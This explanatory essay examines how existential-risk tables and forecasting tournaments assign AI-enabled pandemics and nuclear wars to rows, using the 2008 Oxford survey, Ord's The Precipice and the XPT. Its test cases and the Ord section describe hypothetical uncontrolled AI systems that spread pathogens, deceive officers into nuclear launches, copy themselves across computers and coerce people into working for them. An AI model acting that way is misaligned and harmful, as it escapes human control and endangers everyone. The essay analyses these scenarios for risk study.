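# How existential risk tables and forecasting tournaments classify AI-enabled pandemics and wars

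## Why one catastrophe can belong to two rows

Existential risk research studies events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Researchers often summarize their views in a short table of causes of catastrophe, such as asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI), with a probability for each over some period and usually one for the total. Such a table is a risk budget, and each entry is a row. A forecasting tournament that asks one question per cause produces much the same thing.

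ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, found that unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) makes up most of the total risk in a table by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, at one in ten out of about one in six. On those figures, AI's share is three-fifths. That share is reliable only if the table's rows do not overlap, but an AI system might kill people by spreading a pathogen or helping to start a nuclear war. Such an AI-enabled catastrophe could go in either of two rows in a table that lists AI, pandemics and nuclear war separately.

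Three sets of risk estimates raise the problem, though they were made by quite different methods. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median guesses of participants at an Oxford conference in July 2008 about disasters before 2100. Ord's table in *The Precipice* (2020) gives his own judgements about the following hundred years. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It collected forecasts reaching to 2100 from superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-run forecasts) and from experts on the risks concerned. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants.

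### Cause and means

Classifying by cause puts an event in the row of the agent or technology that brought it about, while classifying by means puts it in the row of the weapon or pathogen that killed people. An asteroid strike goes in the same row either way, because the asteroid is both the cause and the means. A catastrophe caused by AI usually goes in different rows, because software has to act through something else to kill anyone.

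A table that classified catastrophes strictly by means or strictly by cause would not be usable. Sorting by means would leave the AI row nearly empty. Sorting by cause would eliminate the nuclear row, because each nuclear war would be listed under the government decision or technical fault that started it. Actual tables mix the two rules, because "AI" names a cause while "nuclear war" and "engineered pandemic" name means. The overlap comes more from this mixture than from carelessness by the people who fill in the tables.

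In one kind of AI catastrophe, killing by autonomous weapons, the cause and the means are the same. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, examined whether swarms of armed drones could kill a million people across several regions, their threshold for a global catastrophe. They thought it unlikely in the near term, partly because far too few drones are produced for such an attack. A 2019 estimate put worldwide purchases of attack drones at about 2,000 over the following decade. The three researchers saw much more potential for catastrophe in combining AI with nuclear weapons. If they are right, most of the military risk from AI comes from catastrophes that the two rules classify differently.

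This can lead to double counting or gaps. Double counting means including the probability of one event in two rows that someone then adds, or compares as if they were separate. A gap is a possible event that no row's wording covers. For example, if an AI row covers only systems that escape human control and a pandemic row covers only laboratory accidents, neither includes a group that deliberately spreads a pathogen with an AI system's help.

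### The arithmetic of an overlap

Picture two circles. Circle A holds every catastrophe this century in which an AI system is part of the cause, and circle B holds every catastrophe in which an engineered pathogen does the killing. Where the circles overlap lie the pandemics that an AI system helped to bring about. Give A a probability of 10%, B 6% and the overlap 2% (all three numbers are invented). Someone who adds the circles gets 16%, but has included the overlap twice. The rule for the probability of at least one of two events takes it out again:

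P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 10% + 6% − 2% = 14%

What happens to AI's share depends on where the 2% goes.

| Where the overlap goes | AI row | Pathogen row | Sum of rows | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI row (by cause) | 10% | 4% | 14% | 71% |
| Pathogen row (by means) | 8% | 6% | 14% | 57% |
| Both rows (double counting) | 10% | 6% | 16% | 63% |
| Neither row (gap) | 8% | 4% | 12% | 67% |

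Only the last two lines contain an error, but the two correct lines differ the most. AI's share can vary by 14 percentage points even when the budget adds up.

Someone has to judge the size of the overlap separately, because the two events are not independent. A single disaster can put the century in both circles. Multiplying the two probabilities would give 0.6% here, but that method works only for independent events.

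A century could fall in both circles because of a single AI-enabled pandemic, or because an AI disaster happens in 2050 and an unrelated pandemic in 2080. The formula doesn't distinguish these cases. Humanity can go extinct only once, so the second case can't arise for extinction. With a threshold such as a billion deaths, both disasters could happen, and adding the rows would then overstate the chance of at least one catastrophe even if every event clearly belonged to only one row.

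### Five test cases

How much the choice of rule matters depends on which events one has in mind. Five will do to test a table:

1. An AI system that nobody controls spreads an engineered pathogen.
2. People use AI to make and spread such a pathogen.
3. An AI warning system reports an attack that is not happening, and leaders order a nuclear strike.
4. An AI system that nobody controls brings about a nuclear exchange.
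5. Rivalry over AI leads states into a nuclear war in which no AI system is at fault.

In case 1, the argument for the AI row is strong. No person meant the disease to spread, and there would have been no outbreak without the AI system. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes loss of control over a highly capable AI system as the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction, and he leaves the physical method largely open (his example is large-scale modification of the environment). The use of a pathogen then looks like a detail. But the victims still die in an engineered pandemic, and a forecaster estimating deaths from such a pandemic would be wrong to leave them out.

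Case 2 at first seems to belong in the biological row, because people choose to attack and release the pathogen, as they might have done without AI. In his discussion of biological agents, ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that advances in the life sciences already lower the cost and expertise that an attack requires, and AI would be another such advance. But in his discussion of AI, he lists the danger that it will speed up bioscience faster than people can understand or govern it. So the same attack could fall under either heading, even in a careful review. It would belong in the AI row if the attackers would have failed without the AI system, but investigators might never be able to establish that.

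For the nuclear cases Maas and colleagues supply most of the machinery. They distinguish four routes to nuclear use:

- intentional escalation, in which a state strikes knowingly for advantage;
- inadvertent escalation, in which it strikes on incorrect information;
- catalytic escalation, in which a third party's malicious interference sets two others at war;
- accidental escalation, in which weapons fly without a deliberate and properly informed decision.

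They then describe six ways AI could open these routes. States could let AI systems authorise launches or choose targets. AI could speed up conflict and leave people less time to decide. Faults in the AI used in surrounding systems, such as electrical grids, could spread to nuclear command. AI-generated disinformation could mislead decision-makers, and AI could strengthen cyberattacks on command systems. Finally, military AI deployed elsewhere, such as in drones that track missile submarines, could make a first strike look attractive or make the other side fear one.

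An AI system takes part in the nuclear decision itself only in the first of the six. In the other five, it changes the conditions under which people decide. Someone who classifies catastrophes by the means of harm would put all six in the nuclear row. Maas and colleagues call military AI a "contributor" in their title, which in effect treats it as raising the probability of a catastrophe in another row.

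Case 3 is inadvertent escalation, which has a precedent that involved no machine learning. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system was wrong. Horowitz (2026) explained in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a machine-learning system would have to learn from simulated attacks because there are too few real ones. An officer who had come to trust it might be slower than Petrov to suspect an error, which psychologists call automation bias. The system's false report is a reason to put a resulting war in the AI row, while the human launch order and the nuclear warheads are reasons to put it in the nuclear row.

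*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) focuses on who gives the launch order and argues that no government will hand that decision to AI. The American defence act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. Singer's main argument, though, is political. He argues that leaders of any kind would never surrender the most important decision of their lives, so he is unimpressed by an experiment at King's College London in which language models simulating international crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time.

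This is persuasive about delegation but less so about case 3, where nobody delegates and a false warning works by changing what the leader believes. Singer himself thinks AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, miscalculation, and weapons that cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. His article therefore supports either row, because people would start the war but AI would be part of what made it more likely. Horowitz also gives reasons to expect caution, such as strict military testing and a 2022 American commitment to human involvement in nuclear decisions. Those reasons affect how probable case 3 is, but not which row it belongs in.

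Case 4 does not need delegation either. It is catalytic escalation with the malicious third party replaced by an AI system that has escaped its developers' control. Such a system could deceive a government or break into a command system without ever holding launch authority. Maas and colleagues do not extend their analysis to this case, since they mostly set future general-purpose AI aside, and Singer's argument from politics does not apply to it. As in case 1, the facts that favour the AI row are that the agent is beyond human control and that the catastrophe would not happen without it. The facts against the AI row are that states built the arsenals and kept them ready to fire and that, in some versions, officers gave a real order because the system had fooled them. A human decision then comes between the AI system and the deaths, which makes case 4 somewhat harder to place than case 1.

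In case 5 the AI systems work as designed, or do not work yet. Singer describes policymakers who see AI as a winner-takes-all technology and fear falling behind permanently. A nuclear specialist at RAND, an American research organisation, similarly told the World Economic Forum (2018) that leaders might come to think they would lose if they hesitated. According to Maas and colleagues, an AI system might have this effect even before it is in service, as long as the other side believes in it. The causal argument for the AI row, that there would be no race without AI, is weak here. Singer counts the race to build dreadnought battleships as a contributing factor in the First World War, but it would be odd to classify that war's deaths under "battleships". Still, anyone who wants to know how much danger the arrival of AI adds would want case 5 in the AI row.

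Several of these disputes arise because a cause can contribute to an event by degrees, but a table must either count the event in a row or leave it out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of nuclear war this century is 4% without military AI and 5% with it. AI then accounts for one of the five percentage points, but nobody could tell whether a particular war would have happened without it. A forecaster might put none of the five points in the AI row, one, or all five on the ground that any modern war will involve AI somewhere. Horowitz's more hopeful possibility, that fear of AI accidents makes states more careful, is even harder to classify. If that lowered the chance to 3%, AI's contribution would be minus one point, which a table of causes can't record.

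### The outcome each row measures

An event must also be severe enough to count in a row, and the three sources use different thresholds. Sandberg and Bostrom asked about at least one million deaths, at least one billion deaths, and human extinction. Ord's measure is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia. The XPT used two thresholds, the death of more than 10% of humans within five years (XPT catastrophe) and a human population below 5,000 (XPT extinction). These labels are easy to confuse. ÓhÉigeartaigh uses "existential risk" and extinction interchangeably in his review, so he reports Ord's figure for AI as a likelihood of extinction, although Ord's definition also covers outcomes with billions of survivors.

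For a world of eight billion people, four imaginary pandemics show how far the standards diverge.

| Pandemic | 2008 survey: one billion dead | XPT catastrophe | XPT extinction | Ord: existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills 900 million in three years | No | Yes | No | Only if potential is lost for good |
| Kills 1.2 billion at an even pace over ten years | Yes | No | No | Only if potential is lost for good |
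| Leaves 800,000 people alive after a year | Yes | Yes | No | Only if potential is lost for good |
| Leaves 3,000 people alive after a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if potential is lost for good |

Researchers disagree about what the last column would hold in practice. Maas and colleagues cite analyses of nuclear war in which humanity probably survives even if more than 99.99% of people die, as in the third line of the table. They also cite the reply that the survivors might later die out or rebuild a much worse society.

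The cause of a pandemic can determine whether it meets Ord's standard for an existential catastrophe. Suppose the same pathogen kills 95% of humanity within a year in both case 1 and case 2. Both events are XPT catastrophes, and neither is an XPT extinction. In case 2, the 400 million survivors may rebuild, in which case the event does not meet Ord's standard. In case 1, the survivors share the planet with the AI system that released the disease, and if it prevents any recovery, the event is an existential catastrophe. The argument for putting case 1 in the AI row is therefore stronger under Ord's definition than under a death count, because the pathogen caused only part of the damage.

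Whether a risk has its own row can also depend on the outcome being forecast. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main XPT had no question on extinction from pathogens because its funders worried about information hazards (knowledge that could help someone do harm). An AI-enabled pandemic that left fewer than 5,000 people alive would have counted under the tournament's question on AI if it fit there, and otherwise only in the total for extinction.

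## The 2008 Oxford survey

Participants answered the survey at a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre that Nick Bostrom directed, hosted the conference. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted each answer as a grey dot but did not state how many people had answered. The number was probably not large, since *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, *Reason* magazine's report from the opening evening, describes a small audience.

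The Future of Humanity Institute listed 25 speakers, among them astronomers, a physicist from CERN, a virologist, a law professor and two specialists in nuclear terrorism. Only one, Eliezer Yudkowsky, came from an organisation devoted to AI. Toby Ord, then a research associate at the institute, was also on the list. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) described the respondents as mainly academic experts and warned that their views might not represent the wider expert community.

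These were the medians at each level of severity, with extinction first.

| Row | Human extinction | A billion or more dead | A million or more dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number killed by molecular nanotech weapons | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Total killed by superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Total killed in all wars (including civil wars) | 4% | 30% | 98% |
| Number killed in the single biggest engineered pandemic | 2% | 10% | 30% |
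| Total killed in all nuclear wars | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Number killed in the single biggest nanotech accident | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
| Number killed in the single biggest natural pandemic | 0.05% | 5% | 60% |
| Total killed in all acts of nuclear terrorism | 0.03% | 1% | 15% |
| Overall risk of extinction prior to 2100 | 19% | n/a | n/a |

Sandberg and Bostrom presented these numbers cautiously. They left blank answers out of the medians, although a blank might have meant zero rather than no opinion. They also expected several biases, including the availability heuristic (judging an event likely because it comes easily to mind) and unpacking bias (giving a category more probability when its parts are spelled out). Four days after the conference, Sandberg added in his blog post *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008) that people who estimate likelihoods tend to confuse probability with concern.

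Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) also pointed out, in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, that averaging many guesses helps most when people make them independently, and that people who fill in a survey at a conference may well influence one another. Researchers and enthusiasts nevertheless relied on the survey for years. *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says its writer had been using a figure of 10% and could find no better support for it than this survey.

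### What the rows name

The row "Total killed by superintelligent AI" covers deaths by any method, while the rows for the "single biggest engineered pandemic" and "all nuclear wars" cover deaths by a particular method, regardless of who or what started the pandemic or war. Those two rows count people killed *in* an event and the AI row counts people killed *by* an agent, so the same death can fit both descriptions. Someone who dies in a pandemic that an AI system started was killed in the pandemic and, in the ordinary causal sense, by the AI system.

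Respondents gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction in the AI row, which suggests that they did not exclude deaths from a virus or a warhead on the grounds that the AI system did not do the killing itself. Excluding such deaths would leave almost nothing to count in that row.

Aird (2020) entered the figures in a public database of risk estimates and reworded every row as human extinction "as a result of" superintelligent AI, nuclear wars and so on. This is a reasonable summary, but it blurs the survey's distinction between "by" and "in". A reader of Aird's version might suppose that each extinction has one cause and therefore belongs in one row, which the survey's original wording does not require.

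The remaining rows separate pandemics by the pathogen's origin, nuclear attacks by whether they are acts of war or terrorism, and nanotechnology risks by whether they involve weapons or accidents. The nanotechnology weapons were hypothetical products of molecular manufacturing, which would use trillions of tiny machines to build things atom by atom.

The only row for AI covers *superintelligent* AI. Sandberg and Bostrom did not define the term, which usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Yudkowsky's talk gives some idea of what the participants had in mind. According to Reason's *The End of Humanity*, a dispatch on the closing day, he described an AI system that could think a million times faster than a person and keep improving itself by modifying its own code. A missile-warning system that misreads its sensors would not fit that description, and neither would a program that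 helps a chemist or biologist with laboratory work. If weaker AI contributed to a pandemic or a war, the deaths would still fall under a pandemic or war row. If it caused mass deaths in another way, such as by shutting down power grids, no specific row would cover them, and the overall figure for extinction would include them only if nobody survived.

The rows also differ in how they add up deaths. The pandemic row counts only the single biggest engineered pandemic, while the nuclear war and AI rows count total deaths. If two engineered pandemics before 2100 killed 700,000 people each, neither would reach the pandemic row's lowest threshold of one million deaths. Two nuclear wars with the same death tolls would together pass one million in the nuclear war row. If a superintelligent AI released both pathogens, the deaths would pass one million in the AI row but not in the pandemic row.

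Sandberg notes in his post that for many kinds of disaster, the largest event accounts for most of the deaths, so "total" and "single biggest" will often be nearly the same. For extinction, the two could differ only if several disasters of one kind together killed everyone.

### Where the test cases go

Taken literally, the wording places the five test cases like this.

| Test case | Superintelligent AI | Biggest engineered pandemic | Nuclear wars |
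|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Uncontrolled AI spreads a pathogen | Yes, if superintelligent | Yes, if it is the biggest | No |
| 2. People use AI to make and spread one | Not normally | Yes, if it is the biggest | No |
| 3. AI warning error leads to a nuclear strike | No | No | Yes |
| 4. Uncontrolled AI brings about a nuclear exchange | Yes, if superintelligent | No | Yes |
| 5. AI rivalry leads to nuclear war | No | No | Yes |

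Cases 1 and 4 each belong to the AI row and to a row that names the means. Everything in the nuclear column also belongs under "all wars", and so does case 2 if the attackers are a state or a rebel army at war. Case 2 would be harder to exclude from the AI row if the attackers' tool were superintelligent, but then it is doubtful that people would still be in charge.

The talk on nuclear war would have encouraged participants to put case 3 in the nuclear row. Joseph Cirincione of the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that works against nuclear weapons, described how Russian officers mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for an American attack in 1995 and recommended a launch. President Boris Yeltsin overruled them. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) includes this story under the continuing threat of nuclear war and has no separate category for faulty warnings. An error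 by an AI warning system would presumably have gone in the same place.

Another speaker, the nuclear non-proliferation specialist William Potter, classified a false warning by its cause at a workshop the day after the conference. Tickell's *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) gives his view that terrorists might trick a nuclear command system into registering an enemy launch. Potter treated this as a neglected form of nuclear terrorism, although most of the victims would die in a war between states. Case 4 is the same scenario with an uncontrolled AI system in place of the terrorists. It would go in the AI row by Potter's reasoning, and also in the nuclear row by the survey's wording. The difficulty does not depend on AI, since the survey's own rows for nuclear terrorism and nuclear war overlap in the same way.

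### Rows that contain other rows

Some of the overlap between categories was deliberate. The 4% chance of extinction in all wars includes the 1% for nuclear wars, so adding the two counts nuclear war twice. The median for all wars is higher than the median for nuclear wars in every column, at 98% compared with 30% for a million deaths and 30% compared with 10% for a billion.

The gap between the 4% estimate for "all wars" and the 1% estimate for nuclear war suggests that "all wars" also overlaps with other rows. If nuclear war accounts for only one of the four points, respondents must have thought that wars with other weapons could wipe out humanity. Engineered pathogens and nanotech weapons, which have their own rows, are more plausible candidates than rifles and conventional bombs.

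But the extinction figure for nanotech weapons is 5%, higher than the figure for all wars. The two figures are inconsistent if people would use these weapons only in war, because any extinction the weapons caused would also be extinction by war. The inconsistency appears only in the extinction column, since the figures for all wars are well ahead in the other two.

One explanation is that respondents expected some use of the weapons outside war, which would have to account for at least one of the five percentage points. The conference gave them some reason to expect this. Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that desktop factories could give individuals great destructive power, and Treder warned of a world dictatorship. A lone attacker, or a government exterminating its own subjects, could use the weapons without being at war. But speakers also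 linked nanotechnology to war. The first danger in the Future of Humanity Institute's abstract of Treder and Phoenix's talk is an arms race that leads to global war, and Bostrom named nanotechnology arms races among the biggest risks when he opened the conference.

Another possibility is that different people answered the two rows. An example with five invented respondents shows how that could reverse the order of the medians even if everyone answered consistently.

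| Respondent | Extinction in all wars | Extinction by nanotech weapons |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | blank |
| B | 2% | blank |
| C | 4% | 3% |
| D | 8% | 5% |
| E | 10% | 9% |
| Median of the answers given | 4% | 5% |

None of the five respondents gives nanotech weapons a higher probability than all wars combined. The nanotech median is higher only because the two least worried respondents skipped that row. If they left it blank to mean zero, the median should have been 3%. If all five had answered both rows and each had put nanotech at or below war, the nanotech median could not have exceeded the war median.

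Some participants may well have had a reason to skip that row. Treder and Phoenix opened their talk with famous cases of people wrongly calling something impossible, which suggests that they expected sceptics in the audience. People who thought superintelligence impossible could likewise have left its row blank. If they did, the medians for AI are too high as a measure of what the whole group believed, regardless of any overlap.

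A third possible explanation is that respondents were simply inconsistent. A respondent who reads "molecular nanotech weapons" thinks of a specific and frightening scenario, while "all wars" may bring to mind past wars, none of which came near to ending the species. Sandberg and Bostrom expected this kind of error from the availability heuristic. The published medians are not enough to distinguish this explanation from the other two, and all three may have played a part. In any case, a reader can't assume that respondents compared the rows before answering, and so can't assume that they took care to count an AI-enabled catastrophe only once.

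### From a billion deaths to extinction

For superintelligent AI, the median is 5% for a billion deaths and 5% for extinction. No other row has equal medians for these two outcomes. Dividing a row's extinction median by its median for a billion deaths gives a rough idea of how likely respondents thought a disaster of that size was to kill everyone.

| Risk | Extinction median as a share of the billion-dead median |
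|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 100% |
| Nanotech weapons | 50% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 50% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 20% |
| All wars | 13% |
| All nuclear wars | 10% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 3% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 1% |

These ratios are only a guide because, as Beard and colleagues point out, combining a group's medians can give a result quite different from the group's median answer to the combined question. So the 100% for AI does not mean that every respondent, or even the typical one, thought an AI disaster with a billion deaths would certainly kill everyone.

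Still, the contrast is large, and it suggests that respondents pictured an AI catastrophe as all or nothing. Yudkowsky described it that way in his talk. According to Reason's report, he said that there would be no final battle, that nobody could hide from a hostile superintelligence, and that humanity would get only one chance to build a friendly one. The Future of Humanity Institute (2008) scheduled the talk for the last morning, so anyone who completed the survey earlier could not have got this picture from it. An AI system of that sort would keep going until nobody was left, whereas even a terrible engineered pandemic would probably spare isolated or resistant people, which fits the fall from 10% to 2%.

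The 20% ratio is indirect evidence of how respondents handled case 1. If they had counted many AI-spread pandemics in the pandemic row, extinction would probably make up more of that row, because the AI system could hunt down survivors of the disease. The ratio seems to fit human attacks and laboratory accidents better. If so, respondents either counted AI-enabled pandemics in the AI row or did not think about them at all.

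The medians are also consistent with respondents having followed the wording literally, counting case 1 under both AI and pandemics and case 4 under both AI and nuclear war. Pandemics could then account for at most two of AI's five percentage points and nuclear war for at most one. At least two points would be left for superintelligent AI that killed everyone by some other route, perhaps with nanotech weapons. That idea was not strange in 2008, and the abstract by Treder and Phoenix even makes the reverse connection, listing "radically enhanced intelligences" among the dangers of molecular manufacturing. Because the AI row could overlap this much with other rows, the severity pattern is weak evidence about double counting. It is better evidence about the sort of AI that people had in mind, and it gives little reason to think that anyone used the AI row for faulty warning systems or for tools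 in human hands.

### The risks that respondents added

Sandberg and Bostrom did not intend their list to include all the biggest risks, and they invited respondents to add others. Several people suggested a totalitarian world government, disasters brought on by climate change, ecological or resource crises, and "other risks", which might be specific or unknowable. The remaining suggestions were:

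- asteroid or comet impacts;
- contamination brought back by space probes;
- electromagnetic pulses;
- physics experiments;
- genocide and democide (the killing of people by their own government);
- a high-tech attack by a weaker opponent on societies that depend on fragile information technology;
- bad crisis management;
- the decline of quality assurance.

None of these is an AI tool that falls short of superintelligence. The attack on fragile information technology comes closest, and an AI system could assist in one. But the respondents called it a war, so it would already fall under "all wars".

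Unlike most risks on the list, bad crisis management and poor quality assurance don't kill anyone directly. They make other disasters more likely or more deadly, as an unreliable AI warning system would, so giving them separate rows would create more overlap with the rows for war and pandemics. Tickell's workshop recommended that governments plan for several catastrophes at once and for the interactions between them. The survey could not record these interactions, though respondents could allow for them when estimating the overall risk of extinction. That estimate, 19%, also covers the risks that respondents added, and AI's 5% is a little over a quarter of it.

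A totalitarian world government is also hard to classify, because it could ruin humanity's future while killing fewer than a million people, and so fall below the lowest of the survey's three thresholds.

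## The table in The Precipice

Toby Ord published his own estimates in *The Precipice* twelve years after the Oxford conference. His table gives the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. The people whose answers produced the survey's medians may have skipped rows or never compared them. Ord set all of his numbers himself and wrote at length about most of the risks, so he was better placed to keep the rows distinct.

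| Existential catastrophe via | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| *Total natural risk* | *1 in 10,000* |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
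| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| *Total anthropogenic risk* | *1 in 6* |
| *Total existential risk* | *1 in 6* |

"Anthropogenic" means caused by people. The "Other anthropogenic risks" row covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. The separate rows add up to slightly more than the total.

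Ord writes in the caption that the uncertainty is significant and that the numbers should be read as the right order of magnitude, since "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". That puts unaligned AI between about 3% and 30%, and engineered pandemics between about 1% and 10%. A different counting rule could therefore move two percentage points from one row to the other and leave both numbers within these ranges. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird (2020) found even a factor of three surprisingly confident for this subject, and thought it might be reasonable to remain unsure about the order of magnitude itself.

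Ord explained how he reached the figures in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He called them subjective and said that readers of the book need not accept them. The figures allow for humanity's efforts to protect itself. If people carried on mostly ignoring the risks, he would put the total at about one in three.

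Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the moment humanity loses its potential, which may come well before anyone dies. For an asteroid strike, that moment could be the last day on which a deflection mission would still have worked. This affects where some AI-enabled catastrophes belong in the table, because an AI system might destroy humanity's potential first and kill people later.

### What "unaligned" covers

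"Unaligned AI" is the only row in the table that mentions AI. Aird did not think the book ever precisely defines the term, and he listed five kinds of danger that the row might include. Most of them resemble one of the five test cases.

| Aird's reading of the row | Test case it resembles |
|---|---|
| The AI system is not even trying to follow its operators' instructions or values | 1 and 4 (uncontrolled AI) |
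| It is trying to follow them but makes a catastrophic mistake | 3 (false warning) |
| It obeys its operators, who are malicious or hungry for power | 2 (people use AI to spread a pathogen) |
| It follows the values that humanity thinks it has, and these are the wrong ones | None |
| It has no goals of its own but causes harm as a by-product, for instance by destabilising nuclear strategy | 3 and, more loosely, 5 (rivalry over AI) |

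Aird then offered three interpretations of the 1 in 10. It could be the risk from all five dangers together (A), from some of them, with the others negligible (B), or from some of them, with the others substantial but not estimated (C). Aird doubted that Ord could regard the remaining dangers as negligible when the table has a row for a risk of one in a billion. He suspected that each of the first four dangers contributes substantially, and was less sure about the fifth. If Ord meant B or C, Aird thought there might be reason to worry more than the 1 in 10 suggests.

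The book gives some support to a narrow reading. It mostly discusses AI as a system that seizes control of the future, the scenario Nick Bostrom popularized in *Superintelligence*. In a passage reproduced in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, Ord presents programs that learned to play Atari games as a proof of concept for "artificial general agents", so he has in mind systems that pursue goals. In an extract in the magazine Nautilus, he acknowledges worries about surveillance, unemployment and breaches of the norms of war, then turns to risks "on the largest scale".

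Other passages, which Aird quotes, suggest a wider reading. Ord writes that the builders of an AI system might not be trying to give it human values at all, and might want to win wars or make profits instead. Later in the chapter, he says he has focused on an AI system taking control because he finds it the most plausible existential risk from AI, but that there are "other threats too", including people gradually handing over more and more power to AI systems and the deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI. He adds that experts disagree about which threat is the greatest. That makes B hard to believe, since Ord would be unlikely to treat a danger that some experts rank first as negligible.

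The discussion under Aird's post went off in other directions, mainly to whether small disasters should be more common than large ones, and nobody there settled what Ord had meant. The interview with Wiblin and colleagues is more helpful. Ord divided the 10% into a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future:

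P(unaligned AI catastrophe) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Ord took the 50% partly from surveys of AI experts and the public. To support the 20%, he pointed out that the people working on alignment find it extremely difficult and are not very hopeful.

The 50% applies only to systems more intelligent than humanity, so the calculation leaves out catastrophes caused by a missile-warning program or a chatbot that explains laboratory methods. That rules out Aird's fifth reading and, for systems like these, his second. Ord also said he would be much less worried about a highly intelligent system that only answered questions and that nobody could or would turn into an agent. His argument relies on an analogy with humans displacing other species, and such a system isn't much like a species.

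The 20% is harder to interpret because Ord described it in two ways, as the chance that "we lose our whole potential" and as the chance that humanity does not remain in charge of its future. These can differ. If a dictator used an obedient superintelligence to rule forever, humanity would lose its potential while a human was still in charge. Aird's third reading fits the first description but arguably not the second. His fourth fits either reasonably well, since Ord said that the future that AI systems build should be excellent by humanity's own standards. The slow slide also fits, if the systems involved are clever enough.

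Interpretation A is therefore too broad, and C is closest to what Ord said. But C doesn't necessarily exclude the other AI threats from the table, because other rows may include them. If a group used AI to make a virus, the result would count as an engineered pandemic, and if AI destabilised nuclear strategy and led to a war, that would count as a nuclear war. A permanent dictatorship supported by AI could be one of the dystopian scenarios under "other anthropogenic risks", whose estimate of 1 in 50 is large enough to include it. On this view, Ord classified AI takeovers by cause and everything else AI might contribute to by means. This is a conjecture, but it would leave few gaps in the table.

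### Placing the test cases

Case 1, in which an uncontrolled AI system spreads a pathogen, fits most naturally in the AI row. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that such a system would not need robots. It could copy itself to millions of poorly protected computers and then use payment, threats or enticements to get people to do physical work for it, until it ran something like a criminal underworld with the power of a state. He compared this to Hitler and Stalin, who each started as one person and gained power mostly by manipulating others.

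In that story, people might well grow and release the pathogen on the system's behalf. Ord still counts the story as an AI catastrophe, so human participation alone doesn't remove an event from the AI row. The same reasoning applies to case 4, where officers may launch nuclear weapons because an uncontrolled system has deceived them.

Ord's view of when a catastrophe happens strengthens the argument. If the AI system was already unstoppable when it released the disease, humanity had lost its potential before the pandemic began. The outbreak fits the engineered pandemic row better if it made the system unstoppable, for example by killing the people who were about to shut it down. Even then, the loss is permanent because an AI system controls the future. Ord said in the interview that he was not claiming AI was an extinction risk, because a system that had gone badly wrong might keep humans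 alive as the most interesting thing available to it. An outbreak that left many survivors could therefore still count as an existential catastrophe.

Ord's description of engineered pandemics names three sources: research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, state weapons programmes, and terrorists or cults that want to kill everyone. It does not mention an AI attacker. He thought that research accidents added little to the risk and that, over the century, small groups were a bigger danger than states. His estimate for this row is more than 300 times as large as the one for natural pandemics, mainly because, in his view, somebody may be trying to cause mass death. An uncontrolled AI system could also be trying to do that, with more resources than any cult. If Ord had counted such a system in this row, it would have been an obvious fourth source to discuss.

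The nuclear row gives stronger evidence, because he showed how he had calculated it. He put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at 5% and the chance that such a war would end human potential at 2%:

P(nuclear existential catastrophe) = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

The 2% is low because Ord expects people to survive a nuclear war and recover. He noted that the scientists who study nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities would cause) don't suggest it could kill everyone, and that places such as New Zealand could probably sustain an industrial society. These points give little reason to expect recovery in case 4, where an uncontrolled AI system could stop the survivors from rebuilding. If he had included many wars of that kind, the chance that a nuclear war ends human potential would have to be well above 2%.

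The size of the nuclear estimate supports the same conclusion. It is a hundredth of the AI estimate, so at most a hundredth of the AI risk could also be counted there. Either Ord counted case 4 under AI alone, or he thought it very unlikely.

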